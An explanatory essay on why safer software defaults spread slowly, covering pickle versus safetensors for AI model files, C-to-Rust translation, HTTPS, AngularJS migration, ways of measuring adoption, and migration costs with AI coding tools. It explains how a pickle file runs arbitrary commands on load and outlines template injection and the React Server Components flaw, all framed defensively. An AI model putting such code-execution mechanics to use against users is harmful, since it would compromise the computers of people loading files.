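# Why known-safer defaults spread slowly through AI infrastructure, and what predicts the speed

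## What a safer default is and who decides to switch

A default is what software does when the user chooses nothing. Programmers know that some defaults are unsafe, and often a safer option already exists, meaning a method that removes a known class of failure that the current method allows. The safer option may be free to download, yet most software can keep using the old method for years. For example, researchers have publicly warned since 2011 about pickle, the Python language's built-in way of saving data to a file. Hugging Face, which runs the largest website for sharing AI models, released a safe replacement called safetensors in September 2022. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that about 45% of the popular model repositories on that site still contained pickle files in March 2025.

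Four moves to a newer method are documented well enough to learn from: pickle to safetensors, C and C++ to memory-safe languages, HTTP to HTTPS, and AngularJS to newer web frameworks such as React. The AngularJS case differs from the others because safety was rarely the reason for switching.

### How a pickle file runs commands

A trained AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers. To share it, a developer has to write those numbers to a file that somebody else can load later, a step that programmers call serialization. Pickle does this for almost any Python object, which is why people like it. Some objects are awkward to rebuild from plain data, so pickle lets the object's author name a function for Python to call when the file is loaded. By default, nothing limits which function that is. The lines below use a harmless command from the manual page for Python's *pickle*:

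```python
import os, pickle

class Model:
    def __reduce__(self):
        return (os.system, ("echo hello world",))

data = pickle.dumps(Model())   # the sender writes the file
pickle.loads(data)             # the receiver loads it
```

When pickle saves an object, it looks for a method named `__reduce__`. Here that method returns the function `os.system`, which runs text as an operating system command, and the text to run. Pickle writes the function's name and the text into the file. When the receiver loads the file, Python on their computer looks up the function by name and calls it with the text. So the last line prints "hello world" on the receiver's screen, although the receiver asked only to load a model.

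A stranger can put any command in a pickle model file, and it will run when someone loads the file. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a command at the front of the file that deletes everything on the machine. The malicious pickle files that researchers have found on Hugging Face instead steal passwords and keys, or open a connection through which the attacker can control the computer. Python's manual advises people to load only pickle data they trust, but that advice is hard to follow on a site built for downloading other people's models.

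Legitimate files use the same feature. Kellas and colleagues show a library that names a function this way to read a model's numbers back from disk. A loader that refused every function call would also refuse many harmless models. Safetensors avoids the problem by storing only numbers and a short description of them, so loading such a file runs no code from it, according to PyTorch's *Safetensors* page. However, a safetensors file cannot hold the model's architecture, the program structure that the numbers belong to, so the user's software has to get that from somewhere else.

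### Memory errors, plain HTTP and web frameworks

C and C++, the languages behind most operating systems and browsers, require programmers to manage the computer's memory themselves. If a program sets aside room for ten numbers and mistakenly writes an eleventh, the extra number overwrites whatever is next in memory, which could be a password or the address of the next instruction to run. An attacker who can choose that number may be able to take over the program. A memory-safe language prevents programs from reading or writing the wrong memory, either by rejecting faulty code before it runs or by stopping the program when the mistake occurs. Java and Python have done this since the 1990s, with some loss of speed. Rust, first released in a stable version in 2015, does it at about the speed of C, which made it a realistic choice for software that had stayed with C.

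Browsers and websites exchange pages using HTTP, which sends everything as readable text. Whoever runs a café's wireless network can therefore read a visitor's password on its way to the site, or alter the page on its way back. HTTPS encrypts the exchange and requires the site to present a certificate, a digital document in which an outside organisation vouches that the site controls its address. Netscape, an early browser maker, introduced HTTPS in 1994, but for two decades most site owners had to buy their certificates. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service, began offering free certificates to everyone in December 2015.

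A web framework is ready-made code for the routine work of an interactive page, such as updating the screen when the data changes. Google's AngularJS, which dates from 2010, does this with templates, which are web pages that contain small formulas between double curly brackets. Where the template has `{{2 + 3}}`, the visitor sees 5. If a site pastes users' own words, such as comments, into a template, a user can type a formula that AngularJS will run as code in other visitors' browsers. AngularJS's own guide, *Security*, warns that this attack works in every version. Earlier versions restricted the formulas with a so-called sandbox, but the developers removed it in version 1.6 because programmers kept relying on it for security even though attackers could always get round it. React, which Facebook released in 2013, does not search the finished page for formulas and shows inserted text as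 plain text unless the programmer asks for something else. Another reason to leave AngularJS is that it has had no official support since January 2022, so Google no longer repairs newly found flaws.

Still, most teams seem to have left AngularJS for reasons that had little to do with safety. Pano, Graziotin and Abrahamsson (2016), in *Factors and actors leading to the adoption of a JavaScript framework*, interviewed 18 people who choose frameworks. Their list of what matters includes speed, size, ease of learning, the size of the community and price, but not security. Ramos, Valente and colleagues (2016), in *AngularJS in the Wild*, surveyed 460 AngularJS developers and asked about four possible problems with putting code in templates, which is where the attack gets in. All four concerned convenience, such as code that is hard to debug. The list came from what developers were writing online,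 so developers were probably not thinking much about security. The software consultancy Thoughtworks recommended React in November 2016 for its simpler handling of data, and added that it was worried about AngularJS's future. This evidence is consistent but indirect, since none of it comes from a survey of people who left. The AngularJS case is still useful here because it shows what an ordinary migration takes when no security emergency speeds it up.

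### What changes when a default changes

PyTorch, the most widely used library for building AI models, illustrates most of the remaining terms. Its standard loading function used to accept any pickle file. Its developers then wrote a restricted loader, which rejects files that call functions outside a short approved list, and later made that loader the default. This was a breaking change, meaning one that stops some existing code or files from working. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered models only as pickle files and found that 15% had at least one model the restricted loader would reject.

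PyTorch also has an opt-out, a setting that restores the old, unsafe behaviour, but the person who uses an opt-out may not be the person at risk. Flair, a library for analysing text, switches off the restricted loader inside its own loading function because its models need functions that are not on the approved list. Anyone who loads a Flair model with this function gets the old behaviour without choosing it, and perhaps without knowing.

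Changing a default first affects the flow, which is whatever people newly make in a given period. The stock, which is everything now in use, can take far longer to change. If a company writes all its new code in Rust from tomorrow, its stock will hardly change, because its C code from the past thirty years is still running. Moving that stock to the new method, called migration, involves testing and retraining people as well as writing new code, which is often the smaller part of the work.

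A gatekeeper is an organisation whose single decision changes what many others can do, such as a browser maker or a site like Hugging Face. Before safetensors became a default anywhere important, Hugging Face, together with the research group EleutherAI and the model developer Stability AI, ordered an outside security audit of it. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that the results allowed all three to start making it their default format. Their three decisions reached many people who never had to make the choice themselves. A mandate goes further than a default because it is a rule, set by a government, platform or buyer, that requires the safer option, as when a hospital will buy only software that encrypts its connections.

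### Who pays and who is harmed

The person who has to do the work of switching to a safer default is often not the one harmed by delay. A model's publisher has to convert it to a safer file format, but a malicious copy would damage the computers of the people who download it. A phone maker's engineers have to spend time rewriting C code, and if they put it off, attackers break into customers' phones. On a website, visitors' passwords can be stolen until the owner sets up HTTPS.

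Anderson and Moore argue in *The Economics of Information Security* that bad incentives cause security failures at least as often as bad design does, and that a system is most likely to fail when the person who guards it is not the person who suffers. For example, American banks had to refund customers who disputed a card payment, unless the bank could show that the customer was cheating. British banks could usually insist that their cash machines were secure and leave the customer with the loss, yet they spent more on security than American banks and suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore attribute this to carelessness among British bank staff, who knew that complaints would not be taken seriously. If that is right, a large security budget is weak evidence that an organisation has dealt with a risk that falls on other people.

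Suppose an online forum still uses plain HTTP, and moving it to HTTPS would cost the owner $2,000 in staff time. Eavesdroppers steal 50 members' passwords a year, costing each of those members $100, or $5,000 in all. The owner loses only $200 a year, in time spent answering complaints. The switch would pay for itself in under five months for the owner and members together, but it would take ten years for the owner alone. An owner with other things to do will reasonably put it off.

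Two changes from outside the forum could make switching worthwhile for this owner, even if the owner doesn't care more about the members or see the danger differently. A free tool could automate most of the work and cut the cost to $100, which the owner would recover in six months. Or a browser maker could put a warning next to the forum's address. If the warning would drive away $3,000 of advertising income a year, the owner would recover even the full $2,000 cost within eight months of switching.

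The people at risk seldom have a say. Pano and colleagues found that the customer who commissions the work, the developer, the team and the team leader all take part in choosing a web framework. The site's visitors, whose browsers will run the code, are not among them. Hugging Face partly addresses this problem for model files. Its conversion tool lets anyone, including people who download a model, request a safetensors copy of any public model, and then sends the copy to the model's owner as a proposal. The owner still has to accept it, and Casey and colleagues found that most ignore it. The file has already been converted by then, so the work of converting it can't be the whole explanation. Owners may not trust a file they didn't ask for, may have no time to test it, or may no longer maintain the model.

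Even if the person who pays were also the person at risk, adoption could still be slow, because some protections are worth little until many others have adopted them and everyone waits for somebody else to go first. A publisher gains little from a new file format that few programs can read, and programmers have little reason to support the format while few models use it. Anderson and Moore point to SSH, an encrypted way of logging in to a distant computer, as a technology that avoided this problem. It was useful inside a single organisation from the first day, so organisations could adopt it one at a time. Safetensors has some of the same advantage, since Hugging Face also designed it to load quickly, and a team gets that benefit whatever other teams do. In the AngularJS case, too, the company that paid for the move could itself hope to gain faster pages and simpler code.

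### Alignment techniques

An alignment technique is a method of training or checking an AI model so that it behaves as intended. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a well-known example, people compare pairs of answers from a model and mark the better one. A second model learns from these choices to predict which answers people will prefer, and the developer trains the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. The work costs money and can make the model worse at other tasks, a sacrifice researchers call the alignment tax.

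The company that trains the model decides whether to use such a technique and pays for it, while the harm from a badly behaved model can fall on customers or on people who have never used it. In that respect, the company is in much the same position as the forum's owner. Safetensors is a looser comparison, because anyone can open a model file and check its format, and the format completely rules out one kind of attack. Human feedback only makes bad behaviour less frequent, and outsiders mostly have to rely on what the company publishes to know whether it has used human feedback, or how well.

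## How to measure how far a safer option has spread

Published descriptions of how far safetensors has spread differ, even though anyone can open a model file on Hugging Face and check its format. Kellas and colleagues wrote in 2025 that pickle was still the de facto standard for exchanging models. The Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026) calls safetensors one of the most widely adopted formats for model exchange. These descriptions can both be right, because a repository, the folder where a publisher keeps a model's files on the site, can hold the same model in both formats.

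A single adoption percentage depends on what counts as adoption, whether the measure covers all existing models or only new ones, and whether models are weighted by downloads. Each choice can change the result by tens of percentage points.

### Available, default or only option

The broadest measure is availability, which counts every repository where a user could get the safer file. *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of what makes models popular, uses this measure. It marks a model as having safetensors if the site's record of that model contains a safetensors entry, though the same folder may also contain a pickle file. Kellas and colleagues note that publishers who convert a model often keep the pickle version for older programs, as Meta did with Llama 3.1.

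The strictest measure counts only repositories with no pickle files, where nobody can load one by accident. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues examined 16,661 repositories that each had at least 1,000 downloads a month, about 1% of the models on the site. They found at least one pickle file in 44.9% of these repositories, and 21% offered the model only as pickle. So 79% were not limited to pickle, but only 55% had no pickle files. An advocate of safetensors and a company that sells malware scanners could therefore quote different figures from the same study, 79% and 45% respectively, and both would be accurate.

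Neither figure is exact. The 79% includes repositories that use some third format, so fewer than 79% offered safetensors. Elsewhere in the paper, Kellas and colleagues mention 4,553 pickle-only repositories, which would be 27% of 16,661, not 21%. They also looked only at the latest version of each repository, so a program set to fetch an older version could still receive a pickle file that the owner has since deleted.

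The default, which falls between availability and exclusivity, is the file a program loads when the user gives only the model's name. Most users never look at the list of files, so this is the measure that matters for them. It can't be determined from the repository alone, because it depends on the loading program, and two programs, or two versions of one program, may load different files. A researcher would have to install the common loading programs, point each one at repositories that hold both formats, and record which file it loads. The results still wouldn't fully measure the danger to users, because a pickle file is less dangerous if the program opens it with PyTorch's restricted loader.

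### Counting files, repositories or downloads

*A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) reports that 59% of models are in unsafe formats, a higher figure than Kellas and colleagues give, but this is a percentage of files. The researchers found 22,834 model files in 4,023 repositories, and 13,466 were in formats they class as unsafe. Publishers often split a large model across many files, so one repository can add dozens to the total. The researchers also class every format except safetensors as unsafe, including ONNX, a format for moving models between programs. Kellas and colleagues put ONNX in a separate group because researchers have shown that it could be abused but have not seen a real attack. Because the two studies use different units and definitions, the drop from 59% in 2024 to 44.9% in 2025 is not evidence that pickle declined.

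Counting repositories can mislead too, because it gives a model with 1,000 downloads the same weight as one with several million. *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* attributes 80% of the site's downloads to 50 organisations and individuals. If a few of them stopped using pickle, the share of downloads at risk could fall sharply while the share of repositories at risk barely changed.

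In March 2025, pickle looked more common when models were weighted by use. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 29 were available only as pickle, compared with 21% of the whole sample. Kellas and colleagues also found that people downloaded repositories with only safetensors or GGUF (another format, popular for running language models on one's own computer) much less often than repositories with pickle. One possible reason is that pickle models tend to be older and have had more time to become part of other people's software.

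Downloads of an unsafe format can rise even while its share falls. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) repeats a finding from Kellas and colleagues that monthly downloads of repositories containing pickle rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion in the two years to March 2025. Over the same period, the number of repositories above the 1,000-download threshold rose from 2,296 to 16,661. Downloads of repositories containing pickle grew about fourfold while the number of popular repositories grew about sevenfold, so pickle could have been losing share to safetensors the whole time. Some of the growth may not be real, since the 2023 measurements came from two existing datasets that may have been less complete than the later measurements. The rise does show that more people were downloading from repositories where they could encounter a pickle file.

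### Why a download does not show which file someone loaded

Of those 2.1 billion monthly downloads, 1.7 billion were from repositories that held both pickle and safetensors, and the other 400 million or so were from repositories that held pickle but not safetensors. If every download led to one load, people loaded a pickle file between 400 million and 2.1 billion times a month. That range is too wide to tell whether most users were already safe.

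Public figures can't narrow the range because of how the site counts downloads. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that a repository may contain many files, so the site counts requests for just one, the "query file". Unless the model's library has its own rule, the query file is `config.json`, a short text file that describes the model. A program that reads `config.json` adds one download whether it then takes the safetensors file or the pickle file, so the total doesn't show which one it took.

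The download count is also only a rough measure of how many people load a model. Hugging Face includes requests for information about the query file that don't fetch it, so a program that only checks whether its saved copy is up to date can register as a download. The count can also miss downloads. According to an answer in the forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero?*, a program that fetches the model's weights but skips the query file adds nothing. For GGUF, the site counts every file, so copying a whole repository with eight GGUF files adds eight downloads.

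Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* describes a paid add-on that gives publishers an anonymised log of individual requests for their models. A large publisher should be able to use this log to see how many people still fetch the pickle file before deciding whether to delete it. A company that downloads other people's models would have to check its own machines, because the site's report on its staff's downloads shows how much data each person downloaded but, as Hugging Face states, not which repositories or files. HTTPS is easier to measure because every page passes through a browser, and the browser's maker can count how many arrive encrypted.

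### Adding a safer flow to an old stock

Kellas and colleagues' figure of 44.9% describes the stock of popular repositories, whatever their age. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the flow of new ones. It found pickle in 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 repositories that were created between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. The lower figure doesn't mean that pickle has almost gone, because new repositories join the old ones and do not replace them, so the two groups have to be added together.

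| Popular repositories | Total | With pickle | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock in March 2025 (Kellas and colleagues) | 16,661 | about 7,481 | 44.9% |
| New from July 2025 to June 2026 (Qin and colleagues) | 10,023 | 929 | 9.3% |
| Both together | 26,684 | about 8,410 | 31.5% |

As a single sum:

(0.449 × 16,661 + 929) / (16,661 + 10,023) ≈ 0.315

After a year in which nine out of ten new repositories had no pickle, almost a third of the combined group would still have it. The number with pickle would have risen by about 12%, even though their share fell.

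The same calculation gives a rough estimate of how long new repositories take to dilute an old stock. Suppose every year added another 10,023 popular repositories, 9.3% of them with pickle, and nobody changed the old ones. The share with pickle would take nearly four years to fall from 44.9% to 20%, and about eighty to fall to 10%. It could never fall below 9.3%. A faster decline would require owners to convert or withdraw old models, or users to stop loading them.

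The 31.5% is an illustration, not a measurement. No repository is counted twice, because all of the newer ones date from after March 2025, but repositories from April to June 2025 are in neither group. A bigger problem is the assumption that no owner deleted a pickle file from an old repository and no old repository fell below 1,000 downloads a month. Both must have happened to some extent. If owners had removed pickle from a quarter of the old repositories that contained it, the combined share would be 24.5%. If a quarter of all the old repositories had instead dropped out of the popular group, at the same rate with or without pickle, it would be 29%.

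The two teams also detected pickle differently. Kellas and colleagues used file extensions, such as `.pkl`, `.pt` and `.bin`, and acknowledge that an extension only suggests what a file contains. Qin and colleagues started with a longer list of 13 extensions and found 10,125 suspect files. Hugging Face's own pickle scanner had results for 8,859 of these, and the team accepted them all as pickle. They then checked the remaining 1,266, for example by loading PyTorch files on an isolated system. Of these, 685 needed pickle, 580 did not, and the team could not access one.

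A longer list of file endings finds more pickle files, and the extra check removes false alarms, so the differences partly offset each other. The 580 false alarms were just under 6% of the suspect files. If 6% of the older repositories with pickle were also false alarms, the combined share would be about 30%, so the detection method probably explains little of the gap between 44.9% and 9.3%.

It is harder to say why new repositories are so much safer. Publishers may have changed their habits, or the new repositories may come from different publishers or hold kinds of model whose usual software writes safetensors by default. Only a change in habits would give much reason to expect owners of old pickle models to convert them.

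### Following the same models over time

Repeated snapshots seem like the obvious way to find a trend, and Kellas and colleagues took ten over about two years. *When Models Meet Loaders* (Guo, 2026), on the programme of a security workshop in Prague in October 2026, has a more detailed design, with 39 points in time, 41 file formats and 56,533 models. The abstract in the programme gives no trend, so it can't confirm or correct the findings of the other two studies.

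The design shows a difficulty with snapshots, which is that the models in the sample can change. Guo's abstract refers to a snapshot of 10,000 models across 39 time points. If that means 10,000 models each time, there are 390,000 entries for 56,533 different models. The average model would appear about seven times, and most of the sample would have changed between the first snapshot and the last. A falling share of pickle could then mean that owners were converting their models, or that pickle models were losing popularity and safetensors models were replacing them. Because the second could happen without any conversions, a falling share would not by itself show that efforts to promote conversion had succeeded.

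To tell these apart, a researcher has to go back to the same models. They could recheck the 16,661 repositories on the March 2025 list and count how many have gained a safetensors file, how many have lost their pickle file, how many have disappeared and how many have become unpopular. The result would replace the weakest assumption in the stock-and-flow sum with a measured figure. It would also show whether Hugging Face's conversion tool, whose proposals most owners ignore, has made much difference to the old stock.

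### How to choose a measure

1. Write down the decision that depends on the number. If Hugging Face were deciding whether to stop hosting pickle files, it would need to know how many repositories have nothing else, because those are the models that would become unavailable. A company worried about its own staff needs to know which files its computers load, and no survey of the site will tell it that.

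2. Use the flow to judge whether a recent change is working, and the stock to judge how much danger is left.

3. Count repositories to estimate how many owners still have work to do, and weight by downloads to estimate how many users are exposed. Before using downloads, find out what the site counts as one. Where a repository holds both formats, give a lower and an upper figure instead of guessing which file people loaded.

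4. Fix the minimum popularity, the list of unsafe formats and the method of detection before collecting anything, and open a sample of files to see how often the method is wrong. If any of these has to change later, recalculate the old figures as well.

5. Keep the list of items from the first measurement. At the next one, check those items again and report them separately from the newcomers.

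## How to estimate the cost of switching: AngularJS and its successors

Owners deciding whether to leave an old method, and anyone trying to persuade them, need an estimate of the cost of switching. AngularJS is a useful practice case. Google announced years ahead that it would stop supporting the framework, and every team using it had to choose between moving to a newer framework and keeping AngularJS.

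### From AngularJS to Angular and React

*DOM based AngularJS sandbox escapes*, from the web security company PortSwigger, shows how the old AngularJS sandbox worked. The sandbox checked the objects that a formula used and refused dangerous ones, such as the browser window. Even a sandbox without holes would not have been enough, because an attacker whose text is already inside the template can do harm without escaping the sandbox. The AngularJS security guide links to one such attack. The guide mainly advises keeping users' text out of templates, which works only if every programmer on a project remembers to do so.

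Google released Angular 2 in 2016. Despite the name, it was a new framework that could not run AngularJS code, and unlike PyTorch's restricted loader, it had no opt-out. To repeat a line for each item in a list, programmers write `ng-repeat="item in items"` in AngularJS and `*ngFor="let item of items"` in Angular. Changes like this are easy to automate. But Angular 2 also dropped controllers and scopes, the parts of AngularJS that hold a screen's logic and data, so teams had to reorganise their programs as well as translate them.

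*The Rise of Disappearing Frameworks in Web Development* (2023) describes React as a library with a narrow focus, which leaves tasks such as moving between pages to the programmer, whereas Angular includes everything an application needs. A team can therefore use React for one part of a page, such as a search box, while AngularJS runs the rest. For a gradual move to Angular, *Finding a Path Forward with AngularJS* (Thompson, 2021) recommends Google's ngUpgrade library, which runs AngularJS and Angular in one application. Either way, the team must write connecting code that it will later delete, and visitors must download two frameworks until the move is finished.

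In January 2018, the Angular team announced plans to end support for AngularJS, and it later moved the final date to 31 December 2021 because of the pandemic. Thompson, who worked on the team, told users that applications that already worked should keep working, though keeping them might trigger alerts about unsupported software. Teams that needed security fixes after that date could buy them from HeroDevs, which maintains its own copy of AngularJS. Teams could therefore stay on AngularJS past the deadline, either paying a continuing fee or accepting a growing risk, instead of taking on the large cost of migrating right away.

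### Why teams moved, and how many stayed

*On the (un‐)adoption of JavaScript front‐end frameworks* (Ferreira, Borges and Valente, 2021) surveyed 49 developers and found that popularity and ease of learning mattered most in choosing a framework. The preference for popular frameworks first helped AngularJS and later hurt it. For their 2016 study, Pano and colleagues interviewed one developer who had moved to AngularJS because of its larger community and another who complained that React still lacked ready-made parts such as date pickers. By 2022, 42.6% of developers used React and 20.4% used Angular, according to a Stack Overflow survey cited in *The Rise of Disappearing Frameworks in Web Development*.

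A quarter of the developers in Ferreira and colleagues' survey planned to change frameworks. In every project the study examined that had already switched, the migration lasted at least as long as the project had used the old framework. This is presumably calendar time, during which developers were also fixing bugs and adding features, so it doesn't measure how much work the migration took. It does suggest that a team with five years of AngularJS code is unlikely to finish migrating within a few months.

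There is less evidence about teams that stayed. HTTP Archive's *2024 Web Almanac*, based on a crawl of millions of websites, reports React on 10% of pages and the much older library jQuery on 74%, but its discussion of libraries does not mention AngularJS. The most detailed recent count is TechnologyChecker's *Companies Using AngularJS* (2026), from a company that sells lists of websites to sales teams. It found AngularJS on 82,804 live domains in October 2026, almost five years after support ended. That count excludes about 18,600 domains that the company had not managed to rescan recently or judged to be spam. The company's chief technology officer checked a random sample of sites by opening them. Of the 122 where the crawler had detected AngularJS since August, 90 ran it when the page loaded, and many of the others blocked the visit or timed out.

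The figure is reliable enough to show that tens of thousands of public sites still use AngularJS, but not how fast sites are dropping it. TechnologyChecker recorded 228,823 departures after March 2026, 162,912 of them in two weeks of July, when the company changed its detection method. The crawl also misses business applications behind a company login, where a lot of old AngularJS code probably runs.

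Some companies on the list could not migrate even if they wanted to. TechnologyChecker confirmed AngularJS on pages of 64 large companies, and 30 of those pages ran on a supplier's platform, such as a ServiceNow help portal or a SmashFly careers site. A restaurant chain with such a portal has no AngularJS code to rewrite. The supplier controls the migration, so an advocate would do better to approach ServiceNow once than to write to each of its customers.

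### A formula for the cost

A team that does own its code can estimate the cost of migration as a fixed part plus a part that grows with the size of the application:

total days = set-up + number of units × (rewriting per unit + testing per unit)

Set-up is the work the team does once, such as training people, choosing tools and getting the two frameworks to run together. A unit can be anything the team can count and finish separately. For a web application, a screen is usually a sensible choice.

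Suppose a company has 200 AngularJS screens. Each screen needs 2 days of rewriting and 1 day of testing, and set-up takes 60 days, so the migration takes 60 + 200 × (2 + 1) = 660 days of work. If three developers spend half their time on it, they will need 440 working days, or about two years. This is one way a migration can last as long as the projects in Ferreira and colleagues' study.

If an AI tool cuts rewriting to a quarter of a day per screen, rewriting falls by seven eighths, from 400 days to 50. The total falls by only about half, to 310 days, of which 200 are testing. The table adds two more invented cases. In one, the tool fails on 30% of the screens and people rewrite those by hand. In the other, the tool works every time, and the company first spends 40 days writing automatic tests that halve the testing time per screen.

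| Invented case | Set-up | Rewriting | Testing | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything by hand | 60 | 400 | 200 | 660 |
| AI rewrites every screen | 60 | 50 | 200 | 310 |
| AI fails on 30% of screens | 60 | 170 | 200 | 430 |
| AI rewrites, with automatic tests | 100 | 50 | 100 | 250 |

Once rewriting takes little time, a better rewriting tool can save at most another 50 days, so the company should spend its effort on testing. The automatic tests require 40 days of work and save half a day per screen, which makes them worthwhile for any application with more than 80 screens. A small application may never save enough time to justify such work, so a migration can take less time per screen at a large company than at a small one.

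The per-unit figures should come from a trial on a few real screens, including at least one that is large and awkward. Teams usually start with the easy screens, and success on those can be a poor guide to the rest. *Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* (Corchero, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark, RepoMod-Bench, in which the pass rate of AI tools fell from 91.3% on programs under 10,000 lines to 15.3% on those over 50,000. If the units differ this much, the team should sort them into groups, estimate each group separately and add up the results.

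### How much work AI tools have saved

Google's developers have reported savings close to those in the invented example. Ziftci, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google*, describe 39 migrations that three developers carried out over twelve months. AI generated 74% of the 595 code changes they submitted. The developers estimated that the work took half as long as earlier manual migrations, but there was no control group. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (2025) explains that Google's target of saving at least 50% covered the whole job, including finding the code to change, reviewing it and releasing it. People reviewed all the AI's code as they would a colleague's and added missing tests.

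Framework migrations are harder because the new program has to do the same thing in a different way. *ScarfBench* (Pavuluri, McGinn and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI coding agents on 204 tasks that involved moving a Java application between three frameworks, using tests the agents could not see. The best agent on whole applications, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, produced code that compiled in 87% of cases and started in 40%, but passed only 12% of the tests. On smaller applications, the best pass rate was 15%. Only one of the 204 tasks produced a version that passed every test.

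These results probably understate what a company could achieve today, because each agent had only one attempt at each task and newer models have since come out. On the smaller applications, between a third and three fifths of the failures at the testing stage were network or infrastructure problems, which a developer might fix quickly. But the gap between 87% and 12% is a good reason not to treat successful compilation as evidence that a migration has worked.

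Agents do better when they can compare the new program with the old one. *T2J-BENCH* (2026) tests them on moving 63 whole repositories from PyTorch to JAX, another library for building AI models. The best of twenty standard set-ups scored 0.676, while the reference solution scored 0.980. Adding a system that ran the original program and used its results to check the agent's work raised the score of an agent using a newer model, Opus 5, from 0.649 to 0.723.

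### Translating C and similar languages to Rust

AI tools already translate short C programs to Rust fairly reliably. *Fine-Tuning Qwen3-27B for C-to-Rust Code Translation* (2026) cites a system whose translations compiled for 95.5% of 104 small algorithm problems and gave correct answers for 81%. Whole projects don't fit into one request, so a tool has to divide them. *ENCRUST* (2026) describes a system that cuts a project into slices and gives the model a description of how each slice exchanges data with the rest of the program. The model translates a slice, and the tool compiles and tests it, returning any errors to the model for another attempt until the slice passes.

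A translation that passes its tests may still not be memory-safe. Rust lets programmers mark a block of code as `unsafe`, which permits operations that the compiler can't check. A tool that copies C closely tends to produce many such blocks, and *Fine-Tuning Qwen3-27B for C-to-Rust Code Translation* notes that one system designed to reduce them still left large numbers. A company that wants memory safety has to budget for removing these blocks too. Google avoided most of this work on Android by writing new code in Rust and leaving much of the old code alone.

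The largest well-documented translation so far moved Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript outside the browser, from Zig to Rust. Zig, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimated that a small team would need a full year to rewrite Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig. AI agents did it in 11 days in May 2026, using a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Willison (2026) reports that the work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, and that the new version had been running inside Claude Code, a widely used product, for almost a month with few people noticing. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells the model.

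Sumner first spent about three hours discussing the work with Claude to produce a translation guide, then ran a trial on 3 of the 1,448 files. For every file, one agent wrote the Rust code and two others, which saw only the changes, looked for mistakes. In one case the new code gave memory to an older library to close later, then freed it immediately. The code compiled, but the library would have kept using the freed memory. Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output and correcting their instructions.

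Bun's existing tests were also an unusual advantage. They make about a million checks and are written in a different language from the program, so the agents could run them on the Rust version without translating them first. Bun's developers had therefore done most of the formula's testing work years earlier. heise's *AI Porting*, a German news report, notes complaints that the project had changed some old tests so that the Rust version would pass, and that the new code used `unsafe` too freely. Sumner intends to reduce the unsafe code gradually. An old AngularJS application with few tests would take much longer to switch, because somebody would first have to establish what each screen is supposed to do.

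### When the owner has to accept the change

Corchero and colleagues measured what happens when one team prepares migrations for other teams to accept. Bloomberg used AI to propose 2,333 changes to programs across the company, mostly from January to April 2026, and counted the results at the end of June. One campaign moved C++ programs to a newer build system, the software that turns source code into a working program, and the other moved Python programs to a newer way of packaging.

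| Outcome by 30 June 2026 | C++ build system | Python packaging |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed changes | 2,039 | 294 |
| Accepted | 34.2% | 10.5% |
| Rejected | 8.1% | 21.8% |
| No decision | 57.7% | 67.7% |

Most proposals got no answer, as with Hugging Face's offers to convert models to safetensors. Bloomberg's migrations were not urgent, and the teams that received them still had to review, test and release each change. Corchero and colleagues conclude that producing changes faster would hardly have helped.

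They attribute much of the difference between the campaigns to testing. Bloomberg's system compiled each C++ program and ran its tests before sending the proposal, so the owner received a change that already worked. A mistake in a Python package might not appear until the owner had released it. Other explanations are possible, since the C++ campaign started earlier, its programs were more alike, and it had a part-time engineer to help reviewers.

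Acceptance rates also understate the benefit. Owners rejected the proposed change in 51 Python repositories, but they later completed the migration themselves in 34 of these, and in 14 of those 34 they reused most of the AI's work. Anyone planning a similar campaign should still include the owners' time in the cost, even though it doesn't come out of the central team's budget.

### Whether the new framework was safer

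React removes the template attack described earlier, but in December 2025 it turned out to have a worse flaw. Recent versions include React Server Components, a feature that lets part of an application run on the website's server. A visitor's browser can ask the server to call a function, and React decodes the request to work out which function to call and with what data. React (2025) announced that an attacker could, without logging in, send a request that made the server run the attacker's code during this decoding. The flaw received 10.0, the highest score on the standard severity scale.

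As with pickle, a program that should only read data ends up running a stranger's commands. Pickle does this by design, but in React it was a mistake that the developers could fix without removing the feature. They published a fix on 3 December, four days after a researcher reported the problem. Rapid7's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025) records that a working attack was public the next day and that by 5 December the US cybersecurity agency had added the flaw to its list of those attackers were already using, which left site owners about two days to update.

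Whether a former AngularJS team was exposed depended on what it had moved to. The React team confirmed that applications whose React code runs only in the browser were not affected. AngularJS also runs in the browser, so a team that only rebuilt the same screens in React would have got rid of the template attack without taking on the new one. A team that also adopted a framework such as Next.js, which adds the structure that React leaves out and which included the vulnerable code, would have been at risk. The new attack could take over the server, whereas an attack on an AngularJS template runs code in visitors' browsers, so for at least a few days such a team was worse off than if it had stayed with AngularJS.

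In the longer run, switching gave the team software whose developers fix flaws within days. The maintainers of AngularJS have closed its code repository, so nobody can submit new problem reports or fixes there, according to AngularJS's *Version Support Status*. But fixes help only teams that keep installing them, and the formula leaves out that continuing work. HeroDevs gives the example of a company that adopted Angular 14 in mid-2022 and lost official support for it by late 2023. If the invented company spends 20 days a year on updates, five years of them add 100 days to the 310 for an AI-assisted migration. A company that can't spare those days will soon be running unsupported software again.

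## How to build a replacement and convert old files: pickle and safetensors

Moving a model from pickle to safetensors is simpler than leaving AngularJS, which requires a team to rewrite each screen. The model's numbers stay the same and only the file format changes, so a program can do the conversion. Hugging Face offers such a program for free, and the records of its use show how much conversion happens when the tool is free.

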